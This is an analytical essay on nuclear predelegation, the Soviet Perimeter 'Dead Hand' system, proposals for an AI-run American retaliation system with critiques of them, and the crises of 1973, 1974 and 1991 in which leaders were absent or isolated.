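Paul Bracken, in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), compared nuclear alerts to the mobilisations of 1914, with each side's sensors detecting the other's precautions. He thought that in a crisis political leaders would act less as a trigger than as a safety catch, because their main job would be to restrain commanders who were dispersing their forces and preparing to fight without orders. An enemy who killed those leaders might set off the attack he was trying to prevent.

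Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, also thought that command was the main weakness of both arsenals. A government that expects to lose its communications within half an hour has a reason to fire before then, on radar and satellite warnings alone. Blair (2014) later described top-secret American studies, since declassified, that the journalist Eric Schlosser had obtained. All concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders.

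### What Eisenhower authorised

In the mid-1950s Dwight Eisenhower permitted the use of nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory. In May 1957 he approved guidelines for a broader permission, which officials took more than two years to turn into instructions. An early draft, which appears in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the president.

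The historian William Burr obtained the instructions themselves after an eight-year effort. As Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, explains, the authority went to the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, among others. They could use it only when there was no time, or no means, to reach the president, and only after one of these events:

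- a submarine launched missiles at the United States;
- enemy missiles or aircraft attacked a major American force;
- "Sino-Soviet" forces made a major assault on foreign territory that major American forces occupied;
- an enemy attacked the United States with nuclear weapons.

Two of these events could happen without a nuclear explosion. If Soviet tanks overran the American army in West Germany and the president did not answer, the commander in Europe could start a nuclear war. Eisenhower had doubts about this, but it fitted NATO's plans at the time, and he did not believe Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction.

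Eisenhower worried more about loose wording. In June 1958 he told officials that giving the authority to use nuclear weapons to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he had them tighten later drafts so that nobody would assume the authority through accident or misinformation. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the text, and he asked the deputy defence secretary to meet them and make sure they all understood it the same way. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that if the text leaked, allied governments might restrict the weapons on their soil or expel American forces.

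Under the instructions, the authority lasted only until the commander could again reach the president or whoever was acting in his place. The coastal battery in the opening example had no such limit. The orders to individual commands contained further checks, although the government has withheld much of their text. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, officers at the Strategic Air Command had to authenticate a nuclear attack by procedures that the president had approved. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff required the commander to warn his manned forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets. A surviving successor could therefore still recall the bombers, but he could not recall a ballistic missile after launch.

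### Furtherance and the change of 1968

John F. Kennedy kept Eisenhower's instructions in force, and Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964 under the code name Furtherance. According to notes of Johnson's meeting with the Joint Chiefs that month, if nobody could reach the president, power would pass to the vice-president and then to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. There was no vice-president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, takes this to mean that Johnson's circle saw the president and defence secretary as the commanders of nuclear forces, whatever the order of succession. In an emergency, the Speaker and McNamara might both have claimed the right to give a general orders.

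Worse, the orders told commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, if an attack killed the president or he disappeared during one. This applied even if the attack was conventional, small or accidental. History News Network reports that another Johnson-era document set the target as the whole Sino-Soviet bloc except Yugoslavia.

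On 14 October 1968, Johnson's advisers asked him to change the predelegation instructions. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), the defence secretary, Clark Clifford, proposed letting commanders strike one country and not the other, and make a limited response to a small or accidental attack. Commanders would have to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The instructions would also be split into two documents, one of them a summary of agreements with allies. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the existing instructions, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

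There is no sign that any American commander tried to abuse predelegated authority, although abuse by a reckless general is the usual fear. The clearest danger in the declassified record came from the presidents, who had told their generals to respond to an attack by destroying a country that might have had nothing to do with it. Elected leaders and their staffs reviewed the orders in peacetime, with plenty of time to think, and Johnson still left that provision in place for more than four years.

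Nobody outside the government knows whether any of this authority survives. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some of it did (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). Burr notes that plans to keep a lawful successor alive may have replaced it. The American public had no say in the instructions because historians did not mention them in print until the early 1980s.

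### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union kept nuclear decisions with its top leaders, and Blair describes predelegation as anathema in Soviet political culture. In the late 1960s, its planners decided to absorb an attack and then retaliate, a strategy that would fail if the attack killed the people who give the order. Perimeter was one of several backups for that case. The sequence below follows Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), except for the sensors, whose description comes from Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025).

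1. Activation. In peacetime the forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. If a serious warning arrived, the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably confer over a secure network. They could then send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order and gave a reserve command post conditional authority to issue one.
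2. Explosion. Sensors for radiation, ground shock and air pressure would look for evidence that a nuclear weapon had gone off on Soviet territory.
3. Loss of contact. The reserve post would have to establish that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. If the link still worked, the decision stayed with the leaders, who could choose not to retaliate.
4. Transfer. If both conditions held, the authority to launch passed to the reserve post, where a small crew was on duty in a protected bunker.
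5. Command rockets. The post would launch rockets that carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. In flight they would broadcast the launch order directly to missiles in their silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

Colonel Valery Yarynich was one of the officers who perfected Perimeter. In an account of his career, West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system "partially automatic" and says it entered combat duty in 1985.

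*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) reconstructs a November 1984 test of the system from interviews with its Russian designers and operators. American officials confirmed some of the details. The General Staff, working from a mock war room in Leningrad, sent part of the codes that unlock the missiles to a radio station near Moscow. The station then sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a heavy missile, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing unusual.

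### Whether people stayed in the chain

Blair wrote that the radio station needed only a small team to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that everything else was automatic. His description gives the crew more of a maintenance role than a decision-making one. In Nicholas Thompson's 2009 *Wired* article on Perimeter, the crew decided whether to retaliate, and Schwartz and Horowitz follow him in calling the system semi-autonomous. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) summarises Thompson's account.

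Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rejected the doomsday label altogether in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) and said that Perimeter was a communication system with no automatic response. His main evidence is a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw military industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders would switch on in a crisis, after notifying the adversary. Perimeter entered service that same year, and Belyakov would hardly have made this complaint if it already was such a system.

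By 2025 Podvig had become slightly more cautious. He still held that the command system had never operated in the automatic mode and that someone would have had to assess the situation. But he called the crew's degree of autonomy "unknown", and the written record on Soviet command is thin.

Part of the disagreement arises because "automatic" can mean either relaying a launch order or originating one. Everyone accepts that a command rocket could fire a missile without help from the missile's own crew. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* points out that the United States had something similar in its Emergency Rocket Communications System, which also broadcast launch orders from a rocket. Belyakov's complaint makes it very likely that people were still involved in originating the Soviet order, but whether they could have refused is much less certain.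 A crew trained to work through a checklist, with Moscow apparently destroyed and every condition met, may have had a formal choice but very little practical freedom to refuse.

*"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, from Russian Defense Policy, reports that Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had been chief of staff of Russia's missile forces in the mid-1990s, said in a November 2018 interview that Perimeter had been modernised. This is the latest account of the system's condition from someone with inside experience. In July 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev invoked the Dead Hand as a threat in a quarrel with Donald Trump on social media, and Trump announced that he was moving two submarines. Medvedev did not say how the system now works. Podvig thinks the basic procedures are probably still the Soviet ones.

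### An invented example

Whether delegation is wise depends on how often real decapitating attacks and false signs of them are likely to occur, and on how the people or machines in the chain respond to those signs. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a country that has delegated no launch authority faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a decapitating attack, and cannot retaliate if one comes. Suppose false signs of an attack, such as an accidental nuclear explosion during a communications failure, also have a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each year. A duty crew always recognises a real attack, but mistakes false signs for real ones one time in ten. An automatic system launches in response to real attacks and false signs alike. A nuclear strike on the country or its adversary kills 100 million people, and a mistaken launch brings full retaliation.

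| Arrangement | Yearly chance of attack | Yearly chance of mistaken launch | Expected deaths a year, own country | Expected deaths a year, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 1 in 1,000 | none | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Crew, no effect on the enemy | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 110,000 | 220,000 |
| Crew, four attacks in five deterred | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
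| Automatic, four attacks in five deterred | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 |

If delegation deters nothing, it only adds deaths, because retaliation brings nobody back and the crew may fire by mistake. Everything depends on deterrence. A government that counts only its own dead gains whenever

fall in the chance of attack > chance of a mistaken launch.

With a crew, deterring slightly more than one attack in ten is enough. Someone who counts the dead on both sides needs the crew to deter more than six in ten. Each attack that still happens now kills twice as many people, so the combined chance of an attack or a mistaken launch must be less than half the original chance of attack. This gap helps explain why governments adopt arrangements that look reckless to outsiders.

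The automatic system fails both tests even though it deters just as well. Even if it deterred every attack, the country could expect to lose as many of its own people as it would without the system, because a mistaken launch would be as likely as the attack had been. Delegation is worthwhile in the example because the crew is willing to doubt a false alarm, provided that the enemy does not come to expect the crew to doubt a real attack too.

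If surviving crews would retaliate whatever the plan, as Steinbruner expected, an attacker already had much to fear, and a formal arrangement would deter fewer additional attacks than in the example. The numbers would also change in a crisis, which is the only time leaders would activate Perimeter. A real attack is most likely then, but cables are also most likely to fail and officers are most likely to expect the worst.

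### Do people believe a threat from a machine?

Thomas Schelling proposed that a government can make an irrational threat believable by giving up some control over whether to carry it out. In his game of chicken, a driver throws the steering wheel out of the car so he cannot swerve. The American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz reasoned that an automated launch system would make such a threat more believable than any general could, because the ruin of nuclear war would not deter a computer unless somebody programmed it to take that into account. They tested the idea on British respondents.

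All respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030, with Vladimir Putin still in power and the war in Ukraine having ended in 2025. In the ambiguous version of the threat, Putin publicly warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia, and notes that Russian radars and satellites could detect such an attack. In the two explicit versions, he promises to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of one. He keeps the final decision in one of these versions, and in the other he announces that an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically. Respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

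Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and effectiveness by asking whether respondents would support crossing it.

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Everyone saw the ambiguous threat, and then about half saw each explicit version. Explicit threats worked better than the ambiguous one. The share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Automation strengthened the effect. When a computer rather than Putin controlled the launch, respondents put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher and the chance of a mistaken launch over 13 points higher. The share strongly opposed to crossing the line was also higher, at 20% compared with 10.9%.

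The automated version in that study included a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which may have pushed people towards the expected answer. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence, and its counterpart about Putin, from the second study, which they ran with about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024. They used the same milder wording in the third study, in October 2024, with 117 Members of Parliament, each of whom saw all three threats.

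| Automated threat compared with Putin deciding | More credible? | More effective? | Accident seen as likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| Public, 2024 | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |
| MPs, 2024 | No (0.6 points, not significant) | Yes, by about 9 points | No (1.6 points, not significant) |

On average, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, 38.5% when Putin would decide and 39.1% when a computer would. Although automation barely affected their estimate, they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer would decide. On a seven-point scale of opposition, the difference was only 0.18 points.

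These results fit poorly with the theory that automated threats work because people find them more believable. In the second study, people found the automated threat more believable but were not significantly more willing to back down. In the third, MPs backed down even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought that a frightening new machine would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them. The result for MPs needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because it comes from 117 respondents and from significance tests that checked only whether an effect was greater than zero.

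The scenario also differs considerably from the situation Perimeter was designed for. In it, Putin is alive and threatens to use nuclear weapons first to keep territory he has seized. No respondent had to decide whether to kill an enemy's leaders. The experiments support the general idea that giving up control can strengthen a threat, but they provide no estimate of how many decapitating attacks a dead hand would deter.

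### Patience, recall and arms competition

A leader who sees a warning of attack may have only minutes to fire or risk losing the ability to. If he can send the preliminary command and know that someone will retaliate even if he dies, he can wait to find out whether the warning is true. Yarynich told Thompson that Perimeter was meant partly to restrain hotheads in this way. In the invented example, suppose that a government without Perimeter launches on warning and does so by mistake once in 2,000 years, and that launching on warning and waiting deter equally well. The country's expected deaths would be 70,000 a year if it launched on warning and 30,000 a year if it waited with a crewed reserve post.

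Unlike this argument, the claim that automatic retaliation removes the motive for decapitation depends on the enemy knowing about the system. An enemy who knows that retaliation will come anyway gains little by killing the leaders, and loses the only people who could call it off. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret and, Podvig notes, never tried to explain to Washington how far its procedures guarded against decapitation. Belyakov proposed notifying the adversary, but the leaders gave the idea too little support. Even if Perimeter reassured Soviet leaders, it could have done little to deter people who did not know about it.

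It is also doubtful that Perimeter made Soviet leaders more patient. Blair says they adopted launch on warning anyway, in imitation of the Americans. Podvig disagrees, and thinks launch on warning was never more than a very risky technical option for the Soviet Union. He attributes the Soviet ability to wait mostly to the missiles themselves. According to an estimate in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A leader with enough surviving missiles, several command posts and a crew he trusts can wait without automating the decision, and automation would add only the assurance that the crew will not refuse.

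That assurance is hard to withdraw. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled, so a successor who emerges from a bunker twenty minutes after launch cannot stop them. Even before launch, the leaders need a working link to cancel the authority they have given, and the loss of that link is one of the conditions for firing. A strike with another aim, such as a conventional attack on a headquarters that also handled nuclear communications, could sever the link. That would both help to trigger the system and prevent anyone from switching it off. The system would still not fire unless a nuclear explosion followed, but that explosion would not have to be an attack on the leadership.

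Command posts and radio stations also become targets, so the owner has to keep protecting them. Blair wrote, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Podvig's 2006 post, that Perimeter's radio stations near Moscow had grown vulnerable over 20 years, and that a new command post called Kosvinsky had restored Russia's confidence in its ability to retaliate. In the first British survey, explicit nuclear threats increased support for higher military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly add to either effect. This suggests that nuclear threats drive the competition more than automation does, although a survey cannot show how a general staff would react to a new dead-hand system.

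### A dead hand for the United States

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued that new weapons were reducing the time a president had to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers had needed hours to arrive, whereas a hypersonic cruise missile launched nearby might leave six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin considered three remedies: a force that could survive a first strike and retaliate, a policy of striking first on good intelligence, and missiles placed close enough to Russia and China to frighten them into arms control. They found drawbacks in each and offered a fourth, in which the president would choose responses in advance and an artificial intelligence system would detect an attack, match it to one of the approved responses and direct the forces.

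Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that their proposal would go further than Perimeter, because the system would assess the incoming attack and choose the response. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving artificial intelligence control of the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin did not insist on it, but said their main concern was that neither existing plans nor those of their opponents dealt with the shrinking time for a decision.

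Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, argued in *Whither Skynet?* that the time available to the president had not shrunk much. He pointed out that Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives the president more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot get near Omaha, where the Strategic Command is based. Cruise missiles from submarines could threaten Washington, but they had been able to do so for decades.

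O'Brien's second objection is stronger because it holds even if he is wrong about the missiles. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, but in Go the position of every stone is visible. Before a nuclear war, the enemy has every reason to feed false data to the sensors, and once fighting starts he will destroy many of them, so the system would have to make its most important judgement when its information was worst. O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, duplicate communications and an Air Force One that could refuel in flight. He also suggested a "letter of last resort", a British practice in which the prime minister leaves sealed orders aboard each missile submarine. That is also predelegation, but the person who opens the letter can spend days looking for other evidence.

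Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin proposed a more detailed design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After taking office, a president would work through possible attacks with advisers and record a response to each. During a real attack, the system in manual mode would remind the president of the response recorded for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, which the president would switch on in a crisis and announce to the enemy, it would carry out that response. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on what the sensors were reporting, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

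The manual mode has much to recommend it. Lowther and McGiffin note that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision for the first time during an attack, with less than ten minutes to make it. Thinking the decision through beforehand could only help, and would require no automation.

The automatic mode is harder to defend. Algorithms of different designs may still agree on a wrong answer if they rely on the same deceived or damaged sensors. Lowther and McGiffin also do not say who should decide when the algorithms disagree and the president is dead. A president's recorded choices would also go out of date. Until October 1968, American commanders had orders to destroy China in response to a Soviet attack, and it took a meeting of living officials to change them.

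## Nuclear forces under an absent or isolated leader: 1973, 1974 and 1991

Johnson's advisers corrected the orders of 1968 in peacetime, when a healthy president was available to approve the change. Officials have also handled nuclear forces while the leader entitled to direct them was absent or isolated. On the night of 24 October 1973, Richard Nixon's aides put American forces on worldwide alert while he slept. In August 1974 his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check unusual orders with him before acting. In August 1991 the organisers of a coup cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from the Soviet nuclear command for three days. None of these episodes led to a nuclear launch or to fighting between the superpowers.

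### The night of 24 October 1973

The alert came near the end of the war that Egypt and Syria began against Israel on 6 October. Henry Kissinger, both secretary of state and national security adviser, had agreed with Soviet leaders in Moscow on a ceasefire starting on 22 October. Israeli forces kept advancing and threatened to trap Egypt's Third Army, 20,000 soldiers on the east bank of the Suez Canal. Kissinger had encouraged them. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, he told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that there would be no "violent protests from Washington" if something happened overnight.

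Quandt (2023), in *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, cites an Israeli cable reporting that on 23 October Kissinger told the Israeli ambassador the United States would not press Israel to return to its positions of the day before. Kissinger added that he would be fired if anyone knew how closely the two of them were working. Quandt, who ran the Middle East office of the National Security Council during the war, infers that Nixon did not know. If Quandt is right, the president had lost some of his control over policy before the crisis began.

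Nixon was fighting to stay in office. On 20 October he had forced out the prosecutor investigating Watergate (the burglary of the Democratic Party's headquarters and its cover-up). Democrats in Congress were calling for Nixon's impeachment, and he was reportedly drinking heavily. On the evening of the 24th he telephoned Kissinger and said that his enemies wanted to kill him and might succeed. Kissinger thought him "as agitated and emotional as I had ever heard him". Kissinger had just been talking to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about sending troops to Egypt, but did not mention this to Nixon.

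At 9:35 p.m. Dobrynin read Kissinger a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. It proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together, and warned that Moscow might otherwise act alone. Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake President Nixon, and Haig said no. Neither man wanted Nixon awake. When they spoke again at 10:20, Haig asked whether Kissinger had talked to Nixon, and Kissinger answered that Nixon "would just start charging around". Kissinger later said that Haig had refused to wake Nixon, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* repeats that version. Haig insisted on holding the meeting at the White House instead of the State Department, which made it easier to present as the president's own.

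The meeting began at about 10:40 in the Situation Room. Kissinger and Schlesinger sat with Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, William Colby, the director of the CIA, and two of Kissinger's staff. Haig seems to have come and gone. Nobody present held elected office. The vice-president, Spiro Agnew, had resigned two weeks earlier, and the Senate had not yet confirmed Gerald Ford as his successor. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the cabinet can transfer power from an incapacitated president only together with the vice-president, so it could not do so while that office was vacant. CounterPunch (2018) adds that the law required Nixon to name in writing who would take charge in his absence, and that there is no record that he did.

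Moorer argued that the Soviet threat looked premeditated. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and the Soviet airlift of supplies had suddenly stopped, which could mean that the planes were about to carry troops. Kissinger believed that Moscow was exploiting Nixon's weakness. He suggested that if Soviet troops arrived, the Americans might tell Israel to attack the Third Army, but Moorer objected that this would give Moscow a justification for intervening. CounterPunch claims that Schlesinger, Colby and Moorer all opposed the American alert, but Moorer's notes and Schlesinger's recollections suggest that at least Schlesinger, the defence secretary, fully supported it.

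At 11:41 p.m. Moorer, on Schlesinger's direction, ordered all American forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of a five-step scale of readiness. The Strategic Air Command prepared more than a thousand aircraft, and missile crews increased their readiness. After midnight the group also moved aircraft carriers, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted the 82nd Airborne Division. Kissinger hoped to keep all this from the public, but Schlesinger knew that he couldn't, because standing procedures required telephoning reservists at home. Half a dozen officials could put a couple of million people on alert with one order, but they could not control who noticed. Kissinger heard the news on the radio a few hours later.

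Nixon's role is disputed. He told reporters on 26 October that he had ordered the alert, and in his memoirs, which the Nixon Foundation (2014) quotes, he says he told Haig and Kissinger to plan "a firm reaction". Schlesinger remembered Haig returning to the room to report what the president had and had not agreed to. The official history suggests that either Haig only pretended to consult Nixon or Schlesinger misremembered. The telephone transcripts, which were not written for later readers, make it very unlikely that Nixon directed anything before he approved the night's actions the next morning. By then a reply to Brezhnev had gone out in Nixon's name, warning of "incalculable consequences".

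### What Moscow made of it

The officials in the Situation Room had misread Brezhnev. Other Politburo members had helped draft the letter, but he had added the threat to act alone himself, as a bluff. He correctly suspected that Kissinger had let the Israelis continue. The Soviet Union had no serious plans to intervene, and its leaders barely understood Watergate, so they were not exploiting it. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarises an article that draws on newer evidence and similarly concludes that Soviet conduct was "simply a case of bad crisis management".

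Some of Brezhnev's colleagues wanted to answer the alert by mobilising, but he refused. "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first," he said of Nixon. Brezhnev supposed that Nixon's nerves had given way under troubles at home, and he excused the alert for that reason. Nixon had in fact been asleep when it was ordered. Quandt cautions that Soviet records of the war are much thinner than American ones, and the account of Brezhnev's motives may change.

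On the morning of the 25th, an intercepted message seemed to show Soviet troops heading for Cairo. Kissinger called Dobrynin, who said they were a small party of ceasefire observers. In his reply, reproduced in Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, Brezhnev complained that Israeli aircraft were still bombing Ismailia, but the tension was already easing. The Security Council passed Resolution 340, which called for a lasting ceasefire and sent in UN observers and peacekeepers. Washington pressed Israel to let food and water through to the Third Army.

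Nixon then upset the settlement by boasting about it at his press conference, where he called the crisis the most difficult since the Cuban missile crisis and implied that Brezhnev had backed down. Kissinger was furious and asked Haig to telephone Dobrynin in the president's name to explain that Nixon had not meant it.

### Schlesinger's instruction, August 1974

Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974. About two weeks later, newspapers reported that Schlesinger had told the Joint Chiefs to inform him at once of any order from the White House and to take no action without his approval. Accounts of this instruction differ. The Washington Post, in a report quoted by Pearls and Irritations, mentioned only a watch for orders "outside the normal chain of command". Schlesinger later said that any White House order that had not come through him was to be referred to him and held. In the best-known version,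 which Time repeats, commanders had to clear certain orders, above all nuclear ones, with Schlesinger or Kissinger.

The accounts differ on how much authority Nixon kept. In Schlesinger's account, he was closing a route around the secretary of defense, and Nixon could still have given him an order directly and dismissed him if he refused. That route did exist. When Nixon appointed Schlesinger's predecessor, he said he would keep seeing the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in private, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*. In the version that required clearance for nuclear orders, two appointed officials could veto an order from the commander-in-chief.

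The evidence is thin because so much of it comes from Schlesinger. Ford discovered that Schlesinger had given newspapers the story at a lunch with reporters. An official who says he protected the country from a failing president has an obvious interest in being believed. History News Network found that, apart from Schlesinger's remarks, nothing indicated that Nixon or his staff had considered using the military to stay in power. But Schlesinger stood by the story for years, and the official historians accept it, crediting him in a later chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense history with ensuring that Nixon gave no improper orders. Schlesinger probably did issue some instruction of this kind, but it is much less certain that it covered nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that a commander ever had to apply it.

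If Schlesinger issued the stronger version of the instruction, an appointed official claimed the power to block the orders of a president who had won re-election in a landslide less than two years earlier. An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016) calls the instruction "completely extralegal". A rule that lets the defence secretary stop a drunken president's order also lets him stop a sober president's order that he dislikes, because he alone judges whether the president is sober. Ford objected for a different reason. He thought Schlesinger had slandered the armed forces by implying that officers might join in something illegal, and he called this "inexcusable".

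The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* defends Schlesinger's "loyal act of disloyalty" as part of the separation of powers, like a court blocking an executive order. The comparison is poor because courts act in public, under powers the constitution gives them, and a higher court can reverse them. Schlesinger acted in secret and answered only to Nixon, the man he was guarding against. A lawful alternative also existed by August 1974, since Ford was now vice-president and could have joined the cabinet in declaring Nixon unable to serve.

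That alternative takes at least hours, while a nuclear order takes minutes to carry out. A defence secretary who must agree to each order can act in time, but he adds some delay, and a legitimate order may be blocked if he is dead or out of reach. The National Security Archive explains in its history of launch on warning that planners valued speed because many Soviet targets were "time urgent". The delay matters little if the president proposes to strike first, but a great deal if missiles are already on their way. A public law could therefore require a second signature for first use only, which would remove much of the need for secret disobedience.

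On Ford's first day as president that month, he sent Schlesinger a memorandum putting into effect secret emergency instructions for nuclear use that dated back to Eisenhower, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. This arrangement, which passed authority down to commanders, had a president's signature, unlike the secret arrangement to restrain a president, which no president had approved.

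### Three briefcases, August 1991

The Soviet plotters wanted to stop a treaty that would have moved power from Moscow to the republics and was due to be signed on 20 August 1991. The National Security Archive (2011) names Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, and Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, as leaders of the plot. On 19 August the plotters announced that Gorbachev was ill and that a committee was taking over, but they were actually holding him at his holiday house at Foros, in Crimea. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, later claimed that Gorbachev "knew everything and was waiting to see who would win", but Meduza's *Questions about the failed 1991 Soviet coup* (2021) finds no evidence that Gorbachev took part.

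Gorbachev, Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, each had a nuclear briefcase. RealClearWorld's *Is Russia in Control of Her Nukes?* (2010) describes it as a device for following a missile crisis and sending a decision to the military. Gorbachev's briefcase stopped working at 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, when all the other communications out of Foros were also cut. A KGB general told the three officers who looked after the briefcase to stay where they were and keep quiet.

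The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* reports what the Russian prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, learned from the officers involved. Viktor Boldyrev, on duty at the General Staff, discovered after five o'clock that the president's line had failed, asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. At 7:45 the next morning, a colleague told him that a landslide had caused the failure. Boldyrev had already heard about the coup on the radio and drew his own conclusions, but he did not try to reconnect the president until eight, more than 15 hours after the line had failed.

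Boldyrev had reason to be calm because the Soviet Union could launch its missiles without Gorbachev's briefcase. The briefcases sent authorising codes, which confirmed to the General Staff that a strike was legitimate, but the military controlled the separate enabling codes that made the missiles physically able to fire. An unnamed Western analyst told The Moscow Times that the generals could enable most systems without any authorisation. Yazov could also have supplied an authorisation, because he was in Moscow with his own valid briefcase. Stepankov concluded that control had rested with the top generals of the army and the KGB.

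Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had made all three briefcases useless, including his own minister's, by changing the codes during the coup. But he had reason to seek credit, because some reports in Moscow had counted him among the plotters. The Los Angeles Times (1991) printed that claim and withdrew it the next day as unproven.

The land-based missiles had a different commander, Yuri Maksimov. Bruce Blair told the Chicago Tribune that American intelligence had overheard Maksimov order his SS-25 mobile missiles back to base from the field. The blog Vukutu, which reprints the report, interprets this as a signal to Washington that the missile command opposed the coup. The order may only have been a precaution, but it made the missiles less ready to fire, whereas Kissinger's group had made its missiles more ready. The silence from Foros alone would not have met the conditions for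 Perimeter, because the General Staff was still working.

After the coup, Gorbachev was badly shaken by what the plotters might have done. A commission was expected to study American electronic locks for nuclear weapons, according to another Los Angeles Times (1991) report. When the American senator Sam Nunn met Gorbachev on 2 September, he asked about nuclear control during the coup and "was not reassured" by the answer, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

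### The crowds and the army

Yazov's troops entered Moscow early on 19 August, and crowds gathered to protect the Russian parliament building, where Yeltsin had his headquarters. The heads of the air force and the airborne troops, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov and Pavel Grachev, privately promised Yeltsin they would defy an order to storm the building. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles on the night of 20 August. Yazov received a report on the size of the crowd, and no assault took place. The Moscow Times (2019) attributes this largely to commanders who refused to carry out orders. The tanks were leaving by eight the next morning.

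The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) explains why the generals balked. They were not fond of Gorbachev, but they had no confidence in the plotters either, and they expected the army to be blamed for any bloodshed. The plotters would not put their orders in writing. One officer complained that since 1988 he had received such orders only by telephone, and that Gorbachev would then act as if he did not know how the troops had got there.

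The crowd added to that fear. Thousands of unarmed people stood in the way, so soldiers could not occupy the building unless somebody ordered a massacre and answered for it. Commanders had good reason to exaggerate their defiance once the coup had collapsed, and Shaposhnikov later claimed that he had been planning to attack the Kremlin from the air. V. S. Smirnov, an air force colonel who sat in the Soviet parliament, thought that the army would have obeyed any order it received. But nobody disputes that the crowd gathered or that the troops withdrew. The crowd had much less influence over the missile crews, who were far away and could not see it.

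### Time, a common aim and permission to wait

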